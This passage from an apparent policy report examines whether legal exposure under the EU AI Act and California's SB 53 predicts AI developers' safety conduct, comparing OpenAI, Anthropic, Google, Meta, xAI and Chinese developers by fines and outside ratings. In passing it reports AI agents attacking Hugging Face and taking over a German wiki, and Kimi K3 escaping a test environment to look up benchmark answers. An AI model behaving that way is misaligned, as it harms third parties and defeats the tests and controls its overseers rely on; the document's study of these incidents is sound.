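In August, OpenAI had good reason to expect stricter rules. The Commission could now issue fines, California had held a hearing, and two members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure. The act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. Proposing amendments early would let OpenAI help shape those rules.

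The wording of OpenAI's proposal supports this explanation. The proposal defined serious incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets this definition. The takeover of the German wiki might not, because nothing was stolen. Attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems would not, because OpenAI is not a third party. The proposal would therefore expand SB 53 considerably but leave out some of the behavior that worried outsiders that autumn.

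OpenAI's concern for its reputation explains the timing of its proposal at least as well. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly urged OpenAI to show "radical transparency" and asked it for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 3 August he called for a law forcing companies to disclose such hacks. OpenAI made its proposal 18 days later. With the attack public and its victim asking for regulation, OpenAI would have looked very bad if it had opposed stronger rules.

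The third explanation is competitive advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. SB 53 exempts the smallest rivals from its heaviest duties, so the argument is more convincing for large competitors. OpenAI had already paid for new safeguards, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that training on hold. A law that imposed similar burdens on Google, Meta and xAI would stop them from gaining ground while OpenAI slowed down.

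A company can have that motive and still really care about safety. If it wants to be careful but fears losing a race, it has good reason to want the same rules for its rivals. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily, and thought only the leading companies were in a position to do so.

Reputation best explains why OpenAI spoke in August, while the threat of regulation and the wish to bind rivals better explain what it asked for. Its conduct is more informative than its lobbying. The training pause was costly, and OpenAI began it before any regulator ordered one. But OpenAI did not say, when it made its proposal, whether it would monitor models during training if California left the law unchanged.

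## Chinese developers outside the EU Code

If legal threats make developers put more effort into safety, companies with little to fear from European or US state law should put in less. Chinese developers offer the nearest available test. DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Alibaba (the developer of Qwen) make some of the most capable open-weight models, but EU and California regulators have less power over them than over Google or OpenAI.

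### How far the laws reach

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the text of Article 2 in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that both offering a model for download and selling access through a cloud service count as placing it on the market.

As with Meta's models, the exemption for open weights does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of a truly free and open model without systemic risk need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative in the EU, but it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider can also lose the exemption by charging for hosted access.

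Whether a Chinese model falls in the EU's systemic-risk class depends mainly on how much computation its training used. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

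Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, K3 would need only 56 billion active parameters, or 2% of the total, to cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. It is therefore quite likely to be in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

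California and New York set their computing threshold ten times higher. On the same assumption, K3 would need about 560 billion active parameters to cross it, a fifth of the model and an unusually high share for this type of design. Neither state exempts foreign companies, and Alibaba easily passes the $500 million revenue test. But the computing threshold probably excludes K3, as it excluded most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

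When a European business downloads Kimi's weights and builds the model into a product, Moonshot normally remains the model's provider, even if the weights are hosted on a platform such as Hugging Face, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The European business takes over the provider's duties if Moonshot has explicitly excluded use in the EU. It also becomes a provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, which very few businesses could afford.

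California's SB 53 gives no duties to a company that only runs a downloaded model, because the company hasn't trained it. If the company trains the model further, the law applies only if the model's total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. For most downloaded copies of Kimi, then, no one has a developer's duties under Californian law, although European law assigns them to a company in Beijing.

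### Whether Europe could collect a fine

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that the EU has no leverage over a developer with no European assets or revenue. The essay cites as a precedent Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. For such a company, p × C must also be multiplied by the chance that the regulator can collect. Suppose a small developer sees a 5% chance of the €15 million maximum fine and, if fined, a 10% chance of having to pay. The expected cost is €75,000, which would not pay for much testing.

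The EU can reach Qwen through its developer, Alibaba, although Cerqueira Da Costa places Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi entirely beyond the EU's reach. Alibaba owns AliExpress, a shopping site that has many European customers and is already supervised by the Commission under the Digital Services Act. Alibaba's revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so its maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $4.1 billion, not far below Meta's. If exposure to EU enforcement determined conduct, Alibaba should behave more like Meta than like DeepSeek.

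Regulators can also block a service without collecting any money. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. On 11 September 2026, the Commission's spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling AI models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A recall order for an open-weight model could stop the hosted service but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

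Open weights do make one part of enforcement easier. The AI Office can download Kimi K3 and test it without asking Moonshot, whereas it struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

A developer that feared European fines and did not need European users could exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. Tencent has done this with several of its Hunyuan models. This fits the regulatory-threat hypothesis well, since Tencent has valuable European assets, including the Finnish games company Supercell. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released major models under standard open licences with no such exclusion. Alibaba's choice does not fit the hypothesis well unless the company thinks enforcement is very unlikely.

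### The Code and the AI Office's questions

None of the three companies is on the European Commission's list of signatories. It is not publicly known whether any of them received the AI Office's information requests in August 2026.

The copyright questions probably reached the Chinese developers. Euractiv reports that the Commission contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Agence Europe, as relayed by Cornelißen, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Outside researchers found no summary from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot that month. It is less clear whether these companies received safety questions like those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

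The training-data summaries allow an unusually direct comparison because the same duty applied to every provider. Before enforcement began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries that followed the Commission's template, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that all three had published at least one by 7 August 2026. Among Chinese providers, it found a summary only from MiniMax.

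As the hypothesis predicts, the American companies published summaries once fines were possible, and most Chinese companies, which had less reason to expect a fine, did not. xAI's summary supports the hypothesis especially well because the company was suing California over a similar requirement. But the effect was on paperwork about data and copyright, not on severe risks, and even the paperwork was thin, with AIAL mostly grading the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

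### Frameworks, tests and incidents

Chinese companies also publish less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a documented safety framework, while half of all 30 agents had one. Moonshot's agent had public information in one of eight safety categories, tied for the lowest score, while Anthropic's Claude Code had it in all eight.

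Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may not document their compliance publicly. Two native Chinese speakers checked the results, so language is unlikely to explain much of the gap, but chance could. If 15 of 30 agents have a framework, a random selection of five will include at most one that does about 16% of the time.

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 explains Z.ai's framework better than European law does, since the company is also based in China and has not signed the Code. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that made the pledge. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance, promising among other things to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. A year later the Index still found no published framework for Alibaba's agent, so these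 commitments did not reliably produce public documents.

DeepSeek published some safety results for its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It included them after peer reviewers asked for more detail, without any help from a regulator.

The most detailed outside tests of Kimi K3 came from government institutes in Britain and the United States in July 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive operations.

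Forkast reported that Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July, four days after that assessment. Moonshot went ahead with the release and published a technical report alongside the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A delay to improve the safeguards might have achieved little, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. K3 was also well behind the models that attackers might already be able to use.

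In August, K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This resembles the start of the Hugging Face attack, though there is no sign that K3 broke into another company. No report from Moonshot to the AI Office is publicly known. The case therefore provides little evidence about how Moonshot handles incidents, except that it has done so less visibly than OpenAI or Anthropic.

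### Why Moonshot cut its model's hacking ability

Moonshot's next release is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies work on safety only under legal threat. In October 2026, the company announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its models getting better at hacking as it trained them more. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. This approach suits open-weight models better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user can undo refusal training more easily than restore knowledge the model never acquired. A skilled user could still add the missing training.

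Moonshot then compared versions of the model trained with and without the material. In its test, an agent gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The reduction was real but modest. K3 had scored 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Constantin reports that Moonshot measured DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash at 85.7%. Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash at hacking instead of slightly lower.

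Moonshot said it curbed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check their own software, particularly old systems that rarely get a security review. These reasons explain why Moonshot reduced the ability without trying to eliminate it. They also set a low bar, because they allow open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed models do so first.

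Several outside pressures could have contributed to Moonshot's decision to filter its training data. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have started filtering before then, so the published draft did not prompt the decision, but the company may have known that such rules were coming. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to appear responsible to the US government. The British and American test results and K3's escape had also drawn attention to its models' hacking.

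European law is a weaker explanation. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to address, and the Commission could issue fines by October. But Moonshot had not signed the Code and did not cite European rules among its reported reasons. It also apparently had not published the training-data summary, which is simpler and which a company worried about EU fines would probably have done first.

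The decision also did Moonshot little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The case therefore shows that a developer with low exposure to these laws will make a measurable safety improvement when it loses little by doing so, but not that it would accept a large loss or delay, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face attack.

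### Chinese rules and other differences

Chinese developers still face legal threats from their own government. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their models before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A company that fails can lose access to its home market, a much larger loss than most European fines.

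These rules mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, rather than biological weapons or loss of control. They can still affect the comparison, because preparing for a political-content review leaves staff less time for other tests but also forces a company to build filters and testing teams that it can use for severe risks. Companies submit the paperwork to the authorities, so a Chinese company may also do much more testing than its website suggests. If China adopts the proposed export controls, Moonshot will also have a domestic legal reason to limit hacking ability in later models.

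Chinese developers also differ in their resources and customers. American export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so developers there have less computing power to spare for safety tests than Google does. A programmer who downloads free weights signs no contract and cannot insist on a safety report, as a bank buying from Microsoft can. Both differences would lead Chinese developers to publish less safety work even if the AI Act did not exist.

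The two groups also influence each other, so the Chinese developers are not a proper control group. In January 2025, the AI Office worried that DeepSeek would lead competitors to compromise on safety in a rush to release new models, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's (2025) *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. *DeepSeek*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that European officials said much the same. If the officials were right, Chinese competition pulled American safety effort down while European law was pushing it up, and the gap between the two groups would understate the law's effect.

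## Does exposure predict conduct?

Individual cases show no consistent pattern. Mistral published no safety framework, although it could hardly leave Europe. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability despite having little to fear from European fines. A fairer test is to rank the companies by exposure and check whether outside raters score the more exposed ones higher.

### Who is exposed to what

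Developers keep their training compute secret, so several of the coverage entries below are judgments. Turnover is for 2025, except Microsoft's, which is for the year to June 2025. The figures for Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta come from their annual reports, while those for OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's owner) are rounded press estimates.

*Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, takes the company's revenue from its stock market filing. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Anthropic says its new Milan office is its sixth in Europe.

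| Company | EU systemic-risk duties | California and New York duties for large developers | Stake in Europe | Turnover | Largest EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably | Unclear | Germany alone supplies about 6% of sales | $717 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Nearly 30% of sales come from Europe, the Middle East and Africa | $403 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Probably | Unclear | About half of sales come from outside the US | $282 billion | $8.5 billion |
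| Meta | Yes | Unclear | Close to a quarter of sales | $201 billion | $6 billion |
| xAI | Yes | Probably | Grok reaches Europeans through X | About $16 billion (SpaceX) | $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | Several offices, no regional sales figures | About $13 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Six offices, no separate European sales figure | $4.6 billion | $0.14 billion |
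| Mistral | Probably | Probably not | Headquarters in Paris | Under €500 million | €15 million |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Probably not | An app and downloadable models | Undisclosed | Probably €15 million |

The last column mostly reflects company size. Every large company faces the same fine of up to 3% of turnover, so Amazon's would be about 150 times Anthropic's but no larger as a share of turnover. Mistral has the most to lose relative to its size, because €15 million is more than 3% of its turnover. DeepSeek's figure is the least meaningful, because the Commission might never collect the fine.

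State law barely changes the ranking, because California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation whether a large developer has $5 billion in revenue or $700 billion.

### What a breach could cost Anthropic

Suppose the Commission and California both found in late 2026 that Anthropic had broken their rules. The European maximum would be 3% of the previous year's turnover:

0.03 × $4.585 billion = $137.6 million

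California would have to prove 138 separate violations to reach the same total. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as one violation.

The European figure is about to become much larger. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, turnover for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. The same breach could therefore cost eleven times as much if the Commission imposed the fine in January 2027 instead of December 2026.

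Those are maximums. The p × C model uses the expected cost, which also depends on how likely each regulator is to act. The probabilities below are invented.

| Fine imposed in | Europe | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% × $137.6 million = $1.4 million | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million |
| 2026 | 0.1% × $137.6 million = $0.14 million | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million |
| 2027 | 1% × $1.5 billion = $15 million | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million |
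| 2027 | 1% × $150 million = $1.5 million | 50% × $5 million = $2.5 million |

In the second row, California is the greater threat because Europe almost never fines anyone. In the fourth row, the Commission would impose only a tenth of its maximum, and California would count five violations. So the law with the much larger maximum fine isn't necessarily the one a company should worry about more.

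Even the largest of these expected costs, $15 million, would cover only about three and a half hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so Anthropic could lose more by strictly enforcing its own rules than by paying the largest European fine.

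An order to withdraw a model might frighten a developer more than a fine. If we assume that Europe supplies 15% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, suspending all its European sales would cost the company about $630 million a month. After two and a half months, the loss would exceed the maximum fine, and some customers would have found another supplier.

### How outsiders rate the companies

Three sets of ratings cover enough of these companies to be useful, and each measures something different.

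*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from before the federal retreat. It turns the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and answers them from what the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero on that question.

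In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks for the French nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They deliberately set a high standard, and a company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

The newest and broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators drawn from public documents, benchmark results and a company survey. The overall score is an average on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

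| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | At least 60% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | At least 60% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | At least 60% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | At least 60% | 18% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | 0.47 |
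| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

All three ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Index also gives credit for signing the EU Code and supporting safety laws, so its scores partly measure companies' attitudes to the laws whose effect this section examines. One of its seven graders leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case.

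The ratings differ in places, and the rankings are imprecise because they can change substantially with the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google because Meta's framework contained more specific commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

### The rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same companies. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

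The table below ranks eight companies by maximum fine and by Index score, where rank 1 means the largest possible fine or the best score. Seven are the companies in the exposure table that have an Index score, and the eighth is Alibaba, whose maximum fine would be about $4.1 billion. DeepSeek and Mistral have the same maximum fine, so they share seventh and eighth place.

| Company | Rank by fine | Rank by Index score | Difference | Difference squared |
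|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 50.5. Spearman's formula, where n is the number of companies, then gives:

1 − (6 × 50.5) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 303 / 504 = 0.40

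The coefficient has the sign the regulatory-threat hypothesis predicts, but it is weak. With eight companies, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.74 to reach the usual 5% significance level, meaning unrelated rankings would produce one at least that far from zero only about one time in twenty. A coefficient of 0.40 would need about 25 companies to reach that level, and there aren't 25 frontier developers.

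The result also depends heavily on one legal question about one company. If the Commission based xAI's fine on xAI's own revenue instead of SpaceX's, xAI would probably drop to sixth by exposure, and the coefficient would rise to 0.61.

The coefficient is positive mainly because of the two companies at the bottom. Among the five American companies, it is −0.6, because Anthropic and OpenAI have the smallest potential fines and the best scores. SaferAI's ratings cover seven American companies, adding Microsoft and Amazon, and give almost the same coefficient, although it weakens to about −0.2 if xAI is again counted separately from SpaceX. None of these results is statistically significant either, but the American companies show no sign that a bigger potential fine leads to better conduct.

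### Did effort rise near the deadlines?

The second prediction was that effort would rise near enforcement dates. The biggest burst of new safety frameworks came in February 2025, too early to fit that prediction. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published their first frameworks that month, and xAI published a draft, to meet their Seoul pledges. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary.

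The timing of later documents fits the legal calendar better. After its draft framework, xAI published three more versions, each close to a legal date. Anthropic's compliance framework and the American companies' training-data summaries also appeared close to legal dates.

Coincidence could explain some of this. More than 40% of the period from July 2025 to December 2026 falls within five weeks of one of the four legal dates, so a company that published at random times would often seem to be responding to a deadline. The documents that name SB 53 are stronger evidence than the dates alone, and so are the data summaries, because companies had little other reason to produce them that summer.

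Better scores did not follow the paperwork. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings in July 2025, just before the EU duties began. A press account reproduced on Longterm Wiki has the scores, which can be compared with the later round:

| Company | July 2025 | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
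| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

Differences of a point or two may be due only to the raters' judgment. But Google and xAI had both revised their frameworks between ratings, and if the Code had made either document much stronger, SaferAI's scores should have reflected some of the improvement.

The AI Safety Index covers a later interval, during which SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the previous edition ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. By the following summer, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Anthropic's and Google's grades did not change.

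The Chinese companies are a rough comparison group over the same months. Z.ai fell from D to D−, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D−. In grade points, the five American companies lost 0.2 on average and the three Chinese companies lost 0.43. The American companies, which were more exposed, therefore did 0.23 points better, mostly because their grades fell less. This is weak evidence, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI missed a D− by only 0.05 points.

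Companies weakened some commitments as the legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. This matters for the hypothesis because no law required the companies to keep a promise to pause unilaterally, and they retreated from these promises while writing more of the documents that the law did require.

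### Does effort go where regulators look?

That pattern fits the third prediction, that companies will concentrate on whatever regulators check. The Index grades six areas separately, which allows a closer look. The table converts the letter grades into points and averages them for the five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and the three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

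| Area | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The American companies are far ahead in assessing risks and publishing frameworks, which European and Californian law both require. Their lead is smaller in existential safety, which covers strategies and research for controlling much more powerful future systems. These laws address that area less directly. The lead almost disappears in current harms, which comes closest of the six areas to measuring outcomes because it includes how models behave on safety benchmarks and reported harm from companies' products.

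This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts if legal threats mainly produce documents. But xAI's F for current harms, after the image scandal, lowers the American average considerably. Without xAI the gap would be 0.48, still the smallest in the table. American chatbots also have more users in countries where injured people sue and reporters investigate, so their failures are easier to find. Chinese law requires models to refuse many kinds of request, which probably helps Chinese companies on some of the benchmarks.

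The reviewers' comments support the same conclusion. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. The EU Code offers them as one of several testing options, so a company can comply by choosing a cheaper test. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing before such use begins.

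Model security could be an important exception, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, the 16 companies scored 17% on average for protecting their model weights, by far their weakest area, and 11 scored zero. European and Californian law now both cover it. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it, so its Index would not show even a large improvement since 2024.

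Testing the finished product would avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A company can't improve that result by writing a better framework. Four models are too few to show whether exposure predicts the results, but repeated tests before and after a legal deadline would be much better evidence than another round of document ratings.

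### How a real effect could stay hidden

A weak correlation doesn't prove that the laws did nothing. The American companies face nearly the same European duties. If the AI Act had raised every company's safety effort by ten points on some scale, companies at 20, 30 and 40 would have moved to 30, 40 and 50. Their order would be unchanged, so a rank correlation would not show the improvement.

The "Brussels effect" makes this worse. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make separate versions of a product. The effect is strongest when the product is hard to divide by region.

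Developers are more likely to have a single worldwide policy for training and testing than for releases and reporting, because training and testing are very hard to vary by jurisdiction. Google trains a Gemini model once, so if it removes dangerous material from the training data because of European rules, users in Texas and Japan get the same model. A test of whether the model can help build a weapon also covers users everywhere. Releases and reports are easier to limit to one jurisdiction. Meta launched Muse Spark only in the United States, and a company can send the AI Office a confidential report that no other government receives.

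A law can also influence companies that have little exposure to it. For example, a Chinese developer can freely copy the useful parts of an American framework written for EU regulators. Rules also spread from US states; Meta's worldwide framework uses California's computing threshold. This spread narrows the measured difference between more and less exposed companies, even when a law is working.

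Ratings that reward documents have the opposite effect. A law that requires a framework tends to raise a company's score as soon as the company writes one, whether or not its engineers change anything. SaferAI's method has this weakness by design, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Its ratings can't distinguish a company with strong private practices and a thin document from one that publishes good promises and ignores them.

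G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has far less at stake in Europe than Google, yet its framework scored 24%, third among the 12 and above Google's. That would count against the hypothesis if SaferAI had not helped G42 write the framework.

### Companies that were careful already

Selection is a more serious problem than any of these. A company that was already careful can sign the EU Code with little extra effort and then get good ratings, so signing will look like the cause of those ratings.

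The older ratings suggest that much of the present ranking predates the laws. The six highest-scoring companies in Wang and colleagues' study at the end of 2024 were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Five later signed the whole Code. Meta didn't, although it had also scored at least 60%.

For the five American companies that SaferAI rated in July 2025, that rating was a much better guide to later conduct than legal exposure was. SaferAI's scores put them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI. The 2026 Index has the same order except that Google and Meta swap places, so the two rankings have a correlation of 0.9. Ranking the companies by their largest possible fine gives a correlation of −0.6 with the Index. With five companies, only a perfect match would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

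This doesn't rule out that the laws had some influence. By July 2025 companies had known for a year that the AI Act was coming, and some may have improved early. But early preparation doesn't explain why Anthropic prepared more thoroughly than either Google or Meta, which faced larger potential fines.

### Testing the other explanations

Capability explains the overall ranking fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable public models and the three best Index scores. They also have the most dangerous abilities to test for, while Mistral and DeepSeek have had less reason to worry. The laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, so capability and legal exposure tend to rise together and are hard to separate. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because xAI, the main exception, builds powerful models and still got an F.

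**Pressure from customers** explains Anthropic's score well and several other companies' scores badly. According to Sacra, customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. Many of them are presumably businesses that ask hard questions before buying. Meta, which relied on advertising revenue, scored lower. But Microsoft and Amazon sell to more large businesses than almost anyone, and SaferAI gave their frameworks only 18%. Mistral also sells mainly to companies and governments, and it came last in the Index. Business customers may care more about privacy and reliability than about whether a model could help make a weapon.

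Conviction best explains what Anthropic did before any law applied. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested experts with the power to elect most of the company's directors. A company that cared only about avoiding a $138 million fine would be unlikely to give outsiders that much control. Conviction has limits, though. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it thought rivals would carry on, and xAI does not have a good safety record despite Musk's repeated warnings about AI.

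Reputation and ordinary liability fit the sudden changes better than the ranking does. xAI's chemical weapons filters, its image restrictions and OpenAI's training pause each followed a particular failure. Reputation is a weaker explanation for careful work that nobody outside the company would notice.

**Federal pressure** matters little for these ratings because the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, just as the federal government was starting to act. Its influence will be harder to rule out in next year's ratings, when the federal government, the EU and three states will all be pressing the same companies at once.
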